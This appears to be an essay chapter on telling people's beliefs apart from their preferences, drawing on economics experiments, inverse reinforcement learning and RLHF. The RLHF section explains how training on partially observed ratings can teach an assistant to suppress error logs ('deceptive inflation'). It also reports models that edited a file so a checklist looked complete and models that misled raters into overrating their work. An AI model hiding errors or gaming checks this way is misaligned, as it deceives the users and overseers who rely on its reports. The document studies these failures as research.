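Using a large set of American horse races, Snowberg and Wolfers found that misjudged odds predicted the prices of exactas (bets on which horses finish first and second, in order) and similar bets better than love of risk did. These bets helped separate the two explanations because a taste for risk applies to the gamble as a whole, while errors about odds compound across the predictions that make up the bet.

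The test depends on how bettors think about an exacta. If they saw it as a single long shot, and overestimated its chance as much as they overestimate a 1 in 16 horse, the exacta would pay $12 under both explanations and the test couldn't distinguish them. The observed prices suggest that bettors think in steps, at least roughly.

The test also doesn't show whether a "misjudged" chance is a false belief. In prospect theory, the psychological account of risky choice that Snowberg and Wolfers favour, people can know that a chance is 1 in 16 and still give it more weight when they choose. The poker players with the cash-out offer could see the correct probability and still tended to favour long shots. A helper would want to know which is true of a bettor, because telling her the real odds would correct a false belief but might not change the weight she gives to a chance she already knows.

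### Asking people what they expect

Researchers can also ask people what they believe. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski urged economists to collect people's stated probabilities and analyse them together with their choices. He argued that economists, who had traditionally distrusted what people say and preferred to study what they do, were already making claims about beliefs without any data. For example, a researcher who studies why teenagers go to college has to assume something about how much they expect a degree to raise their earnings. There is little reason to think teenagers all make the same forecast as an economist, since economists disagree among themselves.

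He recommended asking people for a percentage rather than offering phrases such as "very likely", which mean different things to different people. Surveys had shown that most people could answer such questions and that their answers were mostly sensible. But the answers are rough. People tend to round to the nearest five or ten, and some who say 50% may mean they have no idea.

The ultimatum game is a good test case. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer close to half. They may care about fairness, or they may be selfish and afraid that the responder will refuse a lower offer.

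Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer is choosing between offering $5, which she is sure the responder will accept, and offering $2. A selfish proposer compares a certain $5 with $8 times the chance that the responder accepts $2. She offers $5 if she thinks that chance is below 62.5%, so a $5 offer alone doesn't show whether she is fair. If she says the chance is 50%, selfishness is enough to explain the offer. If she says 90%, the low offer would earn her $7.20 on average, and she is giving up $2.20 to treat the other player equally.

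An observer can go wrong by assuming that the proposer knows the true acceptance rate. If responders accept $2 offers 90% of the time but she thinks they accept only 50% of the time, he will mistake her caution for a willingness to give up $2.20 to be fair. This is like the mistake about Carol, whose false belief about bluffs made her look as if she wanted to lose.

For *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions and Subjective Probabilities* (2008), Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest ran this game with a large representative sample of the Dutch population. They asked proposers how likely they thought responders were to accept different offers, and used the answers to estimate how much people dislike unequal outcomes. People disliked getting less than the other player, and their dislike grew with the gap, but at a decreasing rate.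 Young and highly educated people minded inequality less than others.

The model that used stated beliefs predicted choices much better than one that assumed proposers knew the true acceptance rates. It also did better on choices that Bellemare and colleagues had not used to fit the model, so the improvement didn't come just from having more numbers to fit. This is good evidence that the stated beliefs contained real information about what people expected.

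The answers may not have been exactly right. A fair-minded proposer may expect others to be as offended by a low offer as she would be, in which case her fairness affects her belief. A selfish proposer who made a generous offer because she feared rejection might prefer to say that she was confident a lower offer would be accepted and was being kind. These proposers had little reason to lie because the sum was small, but people often have more at stake.

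### Paying for accurate answers

Experimenters who worry about careless or dishonest answers often pay people for accuracy. They use a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment from the stated probability and what happens. Under a proper scoring rule, people expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe. If the payment were instead proportional to the probability they gave to the correct result, someone who thought an event was 80% likely would do best to say 100%.

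The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which is closely related to the Brier score. If r is the stated probability of an event and the largest possible payment is 100 chips, the rule pays

100 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if the event happens, and 100 × [1 − r²] if it does not.

Suppose someone believes the event is 80% likely. If she says 80%, she gets 96 chips if it happens and 36 if it doesn't, for an average of 84. If she says 100%, she gets 100 or nothing, for an average of 80. If she says 50%, she gets 75 either way. An answer that differs from her belief by d lowers her average payoff by 100 × d² chips, so she does best on average by reporting what she believes.

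But this calculation assumes that she wants to maximise her average number of chips, which is an assumption about her values. If she dislikes risk, she will prefer an answer that makes the two payments more equal. If her utility is the square root of her payment, for example, she would say about 74% instead of 80%. So an observer who wanted to use her answer to work out her attitude to risk would already need to know that attitude to infer her belief from the answer.

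The usual remedy is to make her score her percentage chance of winning a fixed prize, so a score of 84 gives her an 84% chance. Because she can only win the prize or nothing, she should want the highest overall chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. She then does best by reporting her true belief, as long as she treats a chance of a chance as a single probability.

People don't always respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson (2022) tested a scoring rule of this kind. Participants who got information about the incentives gave less truthful answers than those who did not, and their errors tended towards the middle of the scale. Such a rule can apparently distract people into looking for a clever answer instead of an honest one.

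### Asking Alice

If Alice honestly reported her chance of winning, her answer would settle what she wants. Suppose she calls with a middling hand and needs a 25% chance of winning to break even. If she says her chance is 60%, she wants money, but if she says 15%, she wants Bob to have it.

Suppose an observer offers her lottery tickets for a prize of 25 chips after she calls, and before Bob shows his cards. The tickets take care of her attitude to the risk in the score itself, but she also has a stake in the event he is asking about. Her best answer therefore depends on how much the prize would be worth to her in each case. If p is her real belief, W is the value of the prize if she wins the hand and L is its value if she loses, she should say

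r = pW / [pW + (1 − p)L].

This equals p only if the prize is worth the same to her whether she wins or loses. The formula shows the same problem as Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation.

The cautious Alice from earlier has bet her last 50, and her utility is the square root of what she ends up with. She wants money and thinks she has a 60% chance of winning, so she calls. A prize of 25 would be worth nearly six times as much to her if she loses and has nothing as it would if she wins and has 200. Her best answer is therefore about 20%, because it gives her a better chance of the prize if she loses. Since 20% is below 25%, the observer concludes that she called because she wanted to lose.

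A different Alice does want to lose to Bob, and thinks she has a 15% chance of winning. If she loses, she expects to take him home and won't care much about a few chips. If she wins, the chips will be some consolation, so they will be worth eight times as much to her as if she had lost. Her best answer is about 59%, so the observer will conclude that she wants money. In both cases Alice understands the rule and responds to it sensibly, but the observer infers the opposite of her real aim.

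A much bigger prize would help with the cautious Alice. If the prize were 10,000 chips, its value to her would hardly depend on whether she already had 200 chips or none, and she would say about 57%. A bigger prize might not help with the other Alice, whose feelings about money depend on whether she beats Bob. To correct her answer, the observer would need to know how much more she values money when she wins the hand, which is part of what he was trying to find out.

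He could try asking a spectator who has the same view of the table but no stake in the hand. That would tell him what the spectator believes, but the spectator may not read Bob as Alice does. He could also ask Alice about a hand she is only watching, when she has no reason to misreport her belief. Her answer would show how she generally judges such hands, but perhaps not how she judged this one while flirting with Bob as he bet.

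Alice may also have reasons to lie that are unrelated to the prize. To hide from Bob that she is losing on purpose, she has to sound confident. With a top payment of 100 chips, an answer 30 percentage points away from her belief costs her only 9 chips on average, and one 10 points away costs her 1. She might well pay that to keep her secret. Not paying her at all would remove the incentive to hedge, but also the small cost of lying.

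An observer who kept a record of her answers could detect some of these problems. If the cautious Alice said 20% in a hundred similar hands and won 60 of them, the observer would know that something was wrong. But the observer couldn't tell from her wins whether she was really that pessimistic or was giving the answer that best protected her against losing.

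## Training AI on people whose beliefs are hidden

Economists can study choices where they already know what people believe, or they can ask them. Systems that learn from large amounts of human behaviour usually do neither. Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that people know how the world works, and the standard way of learning from ratings assumes that the raters saw everything that mattered. If the assumption is wrong, the system can only attribute the resulting behaviour to random noise or adjust its estimate of what people want.

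Suppose a woman walks home from work. The short route crosses a footbridge and takes 10 minutes, and the long route follows the river and takes 15. The bridge is open, but she is 90% sure that it is closed for repairs. If it were closed, she would have to turn back, and the whole walk would take 23 minutes. She expects the short route to take 0.9 × 23 + 0.1 × 10 = 21.7 minutes, so she walks by the river, even though she doesn't care about the view.

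Suppose a learning program assumes that she knows the bridge is open. Taking the river path then seems to waste five minutes, so the program infers that she likes the view. By her own estimate the river path is 6.7 minutes better, so with a sensitivity α of 0.5 she would choose it about 97% of the time. Someone who knew the bridge was open would choose it equally often if the view were worth 11.7 minutes to her, five to make up for the longer walk and 6.7 more. This is exactly the difference between the 21.7 minutes she expects the short route to take and the 10 it really takes, so the program has mistaken the whole effect of her false belief for a liking for the view.

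More walks would only make the figure of 11.7 more precise. She could find out about the bridge by trying it, but she has little reason to try a route she thinks is closed. A travel assistant that used the learned reward would take her on scenic detours of up to 11 minutes in every city she visited.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. He may think it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about his preferences.

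### Learning the beliefs first

One remedy is to learn a person's beliefs from tasks where her goal is known, then use those beliefs to infer her goals in other tasks. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* with people operating a device they misunderstood.

Suppose a person moves a cursor with two keys but has mixed up which key does what. The target is on the right, and she presses the left key. A program that knows where the target is can infer that she thinks the left key moves the cursor right. When she later presses the left key and the program doesn't know the target, it can infer that she wants to go right. Without the earlier task, it would have inferred that she wanted to go left.

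The method uses the same value equation as inverse reinforcement learning, but it is given the reward in each training task and infers the transition probabilities the person believes in. It searches for the probabilities that make her key presses most likely, assuming she is noisily rational. It can't estimate them by recording what each key did, because she expected the keys to do something else.

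A single task isn't enough. If the target is always on the right, whatever she presses is consistent with her thinking that every key moves the cursor right. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They also test restricting the possible beliefs, so that she may think one key does what another does, but not that it does something no key can do.

In simulations, a standard algorithm failed to recover a misguided user's reward when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but recovered it accurately when it used the beliefs learned by the new method. A program that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method. Reddy and colleagues connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem. Their algorithm can in principle run without known goals, but they found that this usually made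 the beliefs too hard to learn.

They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks with known goals. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program found that their key presses would have made more sense in a slower game.

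The program then helped them play. Whenever a player pressed a key, it worked out where she expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant. They also rated whether their intended actions were carried out, giving an average of 5.25 on a seven-point scale with help and 2.75 without it.

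This is good evidence that the learned model was useful, but weaker evidence that it described what the players believed, because nobody could check it against their real beliefs. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly might also play as if the game were slower, and she would benefit from the same help. Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the program could infer where players were trying to go from moment to moment, but they tested the recovery of a whole reward function only with simulated users.

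The method assumes that the training goals are known, that a person's beliefs stay the same from task to task, and that she acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. The program must also know or separately learn how the device really works. In the more realistic tasks, the program described a person's beliefs with at most seven numbers. These conditions are reasonable for someone steering a robot arm, but Alice's beliefs may not stay the same across tasks. If her training task were a hand against a player she doesn't want to please, it would show how she judges a stranger's confidence, but she may judge Bob's differently.

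### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the model is then trained to produce outputs that the function scores highly. The raters' choices depend on what they believe the model did, and they may see only part of what it did. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to search the web sees the answer but usually not the pages it read.

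Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what follows. Let s be everything that happened during a task, and G(s) its true value to the rater. She sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s|o) about what happened. The log is worth this much to her on average:

v(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s).

When she compares two logs, she prefers o to o′ with probability

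1 / (1 + exp(−α[v(o) − v(o′)])).

This is noisy rationality applied to her beliefs. Standard RLHF instead treats her choices as judgements of s itself, so it learns how good each s looks to her. Lang and colleagues prove that, when comparisons are unlimited and she always sees the same thing for a given s, the best policies under RLHF are those with the highest average apparent value.

In the main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. It can log any errors or suppress them. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 to the user, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4 if the assistant logs the error and −5 if it suppresses it.

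If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the user can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. A trusting user who considers the two equally likely would value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than a visible failure. A suspicious user who is 90% sure of a hidden failure would value it at −4.4. The table shows the averages if CUDA installs successfully half the time for the trusting user and 10% of the time for the suspicious one.

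| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | Trusting user: true value | Trusting user: apparent value | Suspicious user: true value | Suspicious user: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

An assistant that logs its errors would serve the trusting user best, but RLHF teaches it to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and it makes her overestimate its results by more on average. In this example, RLHF would stop teaching the assistant to hide errors only if she were more than 83% sure that a log without errors meant a hidden failure.

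With the suspicious user, CUDA is so unlikely to install that the assistant should stop, but stopping looks to her like a hidden failure. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to try anyway and log the probable error. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means reducing how much the rater underestimates the assistant's performance in a way that leaves her worse off. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, when doing so in 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

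They prove that if there is no randomness in what the rater sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look it. Both failures are defined only in terms of averages, so a system can meet the definitions without any intention to deceive.

Researchers have since seen language models mislead raters in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites two tests from 2024. In one, by Denison and colleagues, a model edited a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge so that a checklist appeared complete. In the other, Wen and colleagues found that trained models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. The second test is closer to ordinary use because the raters were real people who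 could see the output, though they couldn't fully evaluate it.

### When modelling the rater's beliefs helps

A learner that knew the rater's beliefs could interpret her choices correctly. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message in the log, so if the log has no message about NumPy, the assistant may have installed it or may have stopped after installing Python.

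Suppose the rater values stopping at 1 and a silent log at 3.5, and thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean stopping or a quiet installation. The quiet installation must then be worth 6 to her, because the average of 1 and 6 is 3.5. The learner can work out the value of stopping from other logs that show clearly what happened, but it also needs to know how likely she thought each possibility was. If it wrongly assumed that she gave the quiet installation only a 25% chance, it would put the installation's value at 11.

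Knowing the rater's beliefs isn't always enough. Her choices stay the same under any change D(s) to the values that averages out to zero for every log she might see:

Σ B(s|o) D(s) = 0 for every o.

No number of comparisons will rule out such a change if some reward for the individual steps can also produce it. This happens in the CUDA example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, her choices determine only their average value, 11. Both could be worth 11, or success with errors suppressed could be worth 21 and ordinary success 1. A learner that inferred 21 and 1 would still teach the assistant to hide its errors.

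Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong policy in all four tests, while the version that modelled the rater's beliefs produced the right one in three. In the fourth, its policy still hid errors because of the ambiguity just described. The same ambiguity was present in one of the three successes, and they attributed that success to luck.

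They also prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This makes the approach more realistic, since nobody will know a rater's beliefs exactly. But when ambiguity remains, some of the values that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

Lang and Forré describe a rater's belief as a short list of features she thinks are present, because real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer system. Her rating is the sum of these features, each weighted by how much she likes it. In their example, a simulated robot hand from 2017 was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it stayed in front of the ball instead, and raters watching a video thought it had succeeded. A learner that accounts for the raters' belief that they saw a grasp can attribute their ratings to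 grasping.

In another of their examples, a person rates computer code and fails to notice a security flaw. Suppose valid code is worth 4 to her and a flaw is worth −10. She gives a valid but flawed program a 4. An ordinary learner infers that the flaw doesn't matter. A learner that models her as unaware of the flaw infers only that valid code is worth 4, and nothing about flaws. If she then notices a flaw in another valid program and rates it −6, this learner can infer that a flaw is worth −10 and correct the first program's rating to −6, even though she never learns of her mistake.

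This works in general only if the features of everything the system might do are combinations of features that the rater thinks she has seen, so she has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes. If no rater ever detects a certain kind of flaw, we can't learn how much they would mind it by modelling their beliefs.

Someone still has to supply the list of features and a model of what raters notice. Lang and Forré prove that this model needn't match the rater's own concepts, as long as it is rich enough to express them and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model. One could imitate the rater's blind spots by prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They haven't tested this, and they call imitating raters the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt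 may change what an AI model writes without changing its internal representation of whether a flaw is present.

### When the learner's own picture is wrong

A learner can also misjudge the situation being rated. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that never sees the true state and has to estimate it from recorded observations, using an imperfect model of how the state changes and what each state looks like. They assume that the comparisons reflect correct beliefs about the state given the same record, so any mistake comes from the learner.

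The proof puts an upper limit on the error in the learned reward, with three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and it halves when that number quadruples. The second comes from the learner's mistaken beliefs, and the third from a correction that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons don't directly reduce either the second or the third. With the chosen correction, both grow roughly with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to about a quarter. A particular learner may do better than this limit. Still, the result suggests that a company with plenty of comparisons would gain more from understanding the situations behind them than from collecting more.

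The guarantee holds only if errors about the hidden state fade over time. Zolnouri and Cayci measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the possible next states overlap across different current states, and how much the possible observations do. If the observations overlap by 0.5, the next states must overlap by more than 0.6. Bob's cards don't meet this condition because they stay the same throughout a hand, so their next states have zero overlap. The proof therefore doesn't cover a learner that misreads a fixed hidden fact.

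### How wrong the model of a person can be

These methods all rely on a model of how people turn beliefs and values into actions, and no such model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, study how wrong this model can be before the inference fails. In their setup, the learner assumes one rule for how rewards lead to behaviour, but the person follows another. The inference succeeds if the learned reward leads to the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter test, ranks all policies in the same order.

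Three common models of human choice differ in how much error they tolerate. The assumption that people always choose the best action is highly sensitive to error. Noisy rationality tolerates at least moderate departures, and a related model with a bonus for varied behaviour falls between the two. For a single choice, for example, a wrong α changes only the estimated size of the differences in value, not the ranking of the options.

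None of the three models is robust to a mistake about how actions lead to outcomes or about the discount factor. Hidden beliefs can cause the first kind of mistake. The woman by the river plans as if the bridge is probably closed, while the learner plans as if it is open. To illustrate the second, suppose someone gives up 7 now for 10 three steps later, which is worth 7.29 to her at a discount factor of 0.9. A learner that assumed a factor of 0.5 would conclude that the later reward was worth at least 56, and might advise her to give up 40 for it.

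Skalse and Abate classify a learned reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so these results don't show how much harm a small mistake does. They also assume unlimited data. Within those limits, the results suggest that an approximate account of people's beliefs won't always be good enough.

Steinhardt and Evans argue that checking a model's predictions can fail to reveal that the model is bad. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that represents her as enjoying boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes her goal can predict every day correctly, but two small mistakes about her schedule would reduce its accuracy to 98%. A program that selects for accuracy would then choose the model that is wrong about what she values.

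They consider the objection that real behaviour is more revealing, since someone studying for an exam reads different things from someone who likes reading. They grant that this may help, but point out that models that describe the underlying mechanism better don't always predict better. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, yet the language models that predicted words best had mostly treated a sentence as a sequence.

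A simulation in the same post shows how confident a learner with the wrong model can become. A person has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. One learner assumed that she planned rationally, with some random noise in her choices. After watching her put the task off for six days, it was very confident that she didn't care about it. When she finished on the ninth day, it attributed all her choices to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. A learner that allowed for steep discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

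### Where accurate prediction is enough

Some systems, like the poker programs, only have to predict what people will do, so a wrong explanation does no harm as long as the situation stays familiar.

The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in route planning. Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The trips reflected how travellers traded off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the model's recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16% to 24%.

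Most travellers know the roads they use regularly, and individual mistakes partly cancel out over many trips. If a few drivers wrongly think a bridge is closed, other drivers' trips will still show that it is a good route. If the model only has to suggest routes people will be content to take, it doesn't have to separate a dislike of steep roads from an exaggerated fear of them.

This defence holds for familiar roads and ordinary beliefs. It fails when most travellers share a mistake. Just after a bridge reopens, for example, most may still believe it is closed, and their trips will make the bridge look unattractive. The defence also fails when the app could save travellers time by using information they lack. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about the person with the boring job. If a short cut to her goal appears, the model in which she enjoys the work will wrongly predict that she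 won't take it.

RLHF can be defended in a similar way. If raters see and understand everything relevant, and noisy rationality describes their choices, their comparisons determine the value of every outcome up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. A person comparing two short poems for her own enjoyment comes close to meeting these conditions, but someone comparing two large computer programs after a quick look does not. Lang and colleagues mention combining cheap ratings based on partial information with fewer expensive ones based on full information.

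### Staying uncertain and asking

A learner can also consider several possible pairs of beliefs and values instead of committing to one. It can give each pair a probability and ask a question when the answer would change what it does.

Suppose a navigation app has to choose tonight's route and gives equal probability to two explanations of the woman's walks. Either she thinks the bridge is closed and doesn't care about the view, or she knows it is open and the view is worth 11.7 minutes to her.

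| | Bridge | River path |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't care about the view | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The view is worth 11.7 minutes to her | 10 minutes | 15 − 11.7 = 3.3 minutes |

If the app doesn't ask, it should choose the river path, which averages 9.15 minutes compared with 10 for the bridge. If her answer to a question showed which explanation was right, the app could choose the better route in each case, and the average would fall to 6.65 minutes. The question would therefore be worth asking if it were less trouble to her than 2.5 extra minutes.

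The app could distinguish the two explanations by asking whether she thinks the bridge is open. It could also tell her that the bridge is open and see whether she changes her route, though this works only if she believes the app. Asking which way she wants to go would not help, because she will name the river path under either explanation. Steinhardt and Evans mention that active learning, in which the learner chooses what data to collect, can help when several rewards fit the same behaviour.

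This approach works only if the learner's list of possible explanations includes the true one. If the list left out a false belief about the bridge, even an app that started out uncertain would become confident that she likes the view, and it wouldn't ask her. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which false beliefs people might have.

The person must also be willing to answer honestly and able to answer correctly. Alice may not be willing. The rater who overlooked a security flaw will say that the program has none, because she thinks so. Asking her how bad such a flaw would be would work better, since she can answer that without finding one. Lang and colleagues consider having the rater question the AI system about what it did. That would directly reduce her ignorance, but nobody yet had a reliable way to extract a system's knowledge.

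When asking questions is impractical or impossible, the learner can choose an action that is acceptable under every explanation it still considers likely. Lang and colleagues suggest research on learners that act conservatively in this way. The approach works best when such an action exists. For example, an assistant that isn't sure whether a user minds hidden errors loses little by logging them. In the navigation example, the bridge is the cautious choice because it takes 10 minutes under either explanation, but it leaves the woman 6.7 minutes worse off if she really does love the view.

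## Looking inside the decision maker

The observers in these examples have relied on choices, bets and answers to questions. But a programmer can also read a program's code, and neuroscientists can record some of the activity in a brain. Looking inside might separate Alice's belief from her aim if she keeps them in different places. It does help, but someone still has to work out what each part means.

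### Alice as a short program

In a follow-up to his poker example, Armstrong writes Alice as a few lines of code. The program computes

P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

and calls if P is above 0.5. The number h₁ is her chance of winning if Bob's cards are random. The number h₂ comes from Bob's manner and falls when he looks confident. (Armstrong's wording at one point has it rise, but the formula needs it to fall.) The weight a sets how much her cards count compared with Bob's manner.

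Suppose h₁ is 0.999 because she has four tens, and h₂ is 0.1 because Bob looks very sure of himself. Armstrong also considers a program that reverses the inequality and calls when P is below 0.5.

| Weight on her cards | P | Calls if P is above 0.5 | Calls if P is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | Call | Fold |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | Fold | Call |

This is the same table as in the original poker hand. Two programs call and two fold, but the observer can now see which program he has. The direction of the inequality looks like Alice's aim, and the weight looks like the source of her belief.

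That reading depends on the name "P" and on what h₂ means. The code shows only that h₂ falls when Bob looks confident. Perhaps Alice thinks Bob looks confident when he is bluffing, so a low h₂ means he has a poor hand. If the program puts nearly all the weight on h₂ and folds when P is low, Alice would then be folding because she expects to win. The same code could therefore describe an Alice who wants money and thinks Bob has a strong hand, or an Alice who wants to lose and thinks he is bluffing.

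Armstrong's test checks how h₂ changes after Bob shows his cards. Suppose Bob looks confident and then turns over a strong hand. If h₂ estimates Alice's chance of winning and learns from experience, it should be lower the next time Bob looks confident. If it rises instead, the original label was probably wrong. The label would have more support if h₂ also rose when Alice's own cards were better.

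A bad learner can fail this test, as Armstrong shows with the word game Codenames. Bob says "Aquatic" to point his teammate Alice to the word "Dolphin". She picks "New York", and every correction makes her picture of Bob's associations worse, so she looks as if she is trying to lose. Armstrong thinks an observer could still conclude that she is trying to win if the faulty part belongs to a larger model she uses whenever she thinks about Bob. He argues that when a program's internal parts are rich enough and well connected to the world, only a few interpretations make sense. An observer still has to judge what makes sense, much as a charitable interpreter does.

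Passing the test doesn't fully isolate a belief either, because new evidence also shifts a weight that mixes belief with value, as the case of Mr. Smith showed. To tell the two apart, the observer needs to know where the weight settles as well as which way it moves. If Alice wins 60% of such hands and h₂ settles at 60% whatever the stakes, it is behaving like a probability. If it settles elsewhere, it may be a mistaken probability or one mixed with what she wants.

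### Fitting beliefs and rewards to an animal

Nobody can read an animal's code, so neuroscientists have tried to infer its beliefs from behaviour first and then look for them in its brain. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, described a method for the first step. They assume that the animal is rational, meaning that it chooses the best actions given its own rewards and beliefs about the task, apart from a little noise, but that those beliefs may be wrong.

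In the task, an animal can look for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears out of sight, and the colour on each box is an unreliable clue to whether food is inside. Walking between the boxes and pressing a button to open one both reduce the animal's total reward, while resting in the middle adds a little to it. The animal knows how the task is built but may be wrong about the numbers, such as how quickly food returns.

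In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), Pitkow describes the method as comparing the animal with a family of artificial agents. Each agent behaves in the best way for a different imagined world, and the researchers look for the one that acts most like the animal. In practice, the program starts with a guess about the animal's assumptions and costs. It calculates what the animal would have believed at each moment, given what it had seen, then adjusts the guess to make the observed actions more likely. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. This process estimates the rewards, the assumptions about the task and the moment-by-moment beliefs together.

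*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) extended the method to steering. A target, called a firefly, flashes briefly in a virtual world. The agent has to travel to the target's location with only a noisy sense of its own movement, and gets a reward if it stops close enough. An agent that stops short may think it has gone further than it has, or may not find the extra distance worth the effort.

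In both studies the method recovered the assumptions and rewards of simulated agents, within the error expected from limited data. This doesn't contradict the proofs that behaviour leaves beliefs and rewards undetermined, because the researchers allowed only a few chosen numbers to vary and the simulated agents followed the model exactly. Daptardar and colleagues say that finding both is "in general, an ill-posed problem" unless the model is constrained enough. A real animal might enjoy pressing the button, and the method would not detect this unless the researchers had included a number for it in the model.

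### What brain activity adds

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) takes the second step, from behaviour to neural activity. The team tested the method on an artificial neural network they had trained to forage. Pitkow reports that they inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour and then found the properties of its activity that implemented those beliefs. In Rice University's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, he argues that if the modelled thoughts and the brain's activity change in parallel, researchers can be more confident that they have captured what the brain is computing.

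Pitkow and Schrater also worked on a study of real monkeys, *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (Shahidi, Franch and colleagues, 2024). Two monkeys moved freely between two food boxes 120 cm apart. When a monkey pressed a box's button, food returned to that box after a random delay averaging 10 to 30 seconds, then stayed until the next press. The monkeys could not see whether food was there. Over 30 sessions, the researchers recorded 1,323 neurons and small groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

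The monkeys seemed to know that waiting improved their chances. When a press after a long wait produced nothing, they waited 42% longer before the next press than after a rewarded one. After a short wait, the difference was only 10%. Shahidi and colleagues could estimate from the recordings how long a monkey had waited and how much reward the box had recently given. These estimates predicted the monkey's next choice better than the true waiting times and rewards did, which suggests that the recordings reflected the monkey's own imperfect sense of both.

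This study looked for observable quantities, such as waiting time, in neural activity and did not fit beliefs and rewards with inverse rational control. This matters because two explanations of the same choice can imply beliefs that rise and fall together. Suppose a monkey presses after waiting 10 seconds. It may think food takes 10 seconds on average to return, which gives a 63% chance that food is there, and dislike pressing 63% as much as it likes a portion of food. Or it may think food takes 30 seconds on average, which gives a 28% chance, and dislike pressing only 28% as much as it likes a portion. In both cases, the monkey's estimate of the chance rises steadily as it waits, so neurons that track waiting time would fit either explanation.

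Doubling the portion would make the two monkeys behave slightly differently, since the one that expects food sooner would press after 3.8 seconds and the other after 4.6. Neural data could help more if researchers found activity that followed the chance of food but did not change with portion size or the effort of pressing. Activity that merely predicts choices well may combine what the monkey expects with how hungry it is.

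### Language models that take notes on their opponents

Language models can write down what they think of another player, which seems to make their beliefs much easier to find. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of Anthropic's language model Claude play Texas hold'em against one another in 20 sessions of 100 hands each. The players could keep a file of notes between hands in half of the sessions. They got advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

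Another copy of the model graded the notes from 0 to 5. A note that didn't mention opponents scored 0, a label such as "aggressive player" scored 2, and a prediction of what an opponent would do in a particular situation scored 3. A note about what an opponent thought of the writer scored 5. Players with notes reached grades 3 to 5, while players without them scored 0 in every session. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of opponent modelling.

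That conclusion is too strong, because the grades came from the note files, which Lin and Hou had forbidden the other players to create. Those players could hardly have scored above 0, whatever they thought about their opponents. Lin and Hou acknowledge that the instructions differed between the groups.

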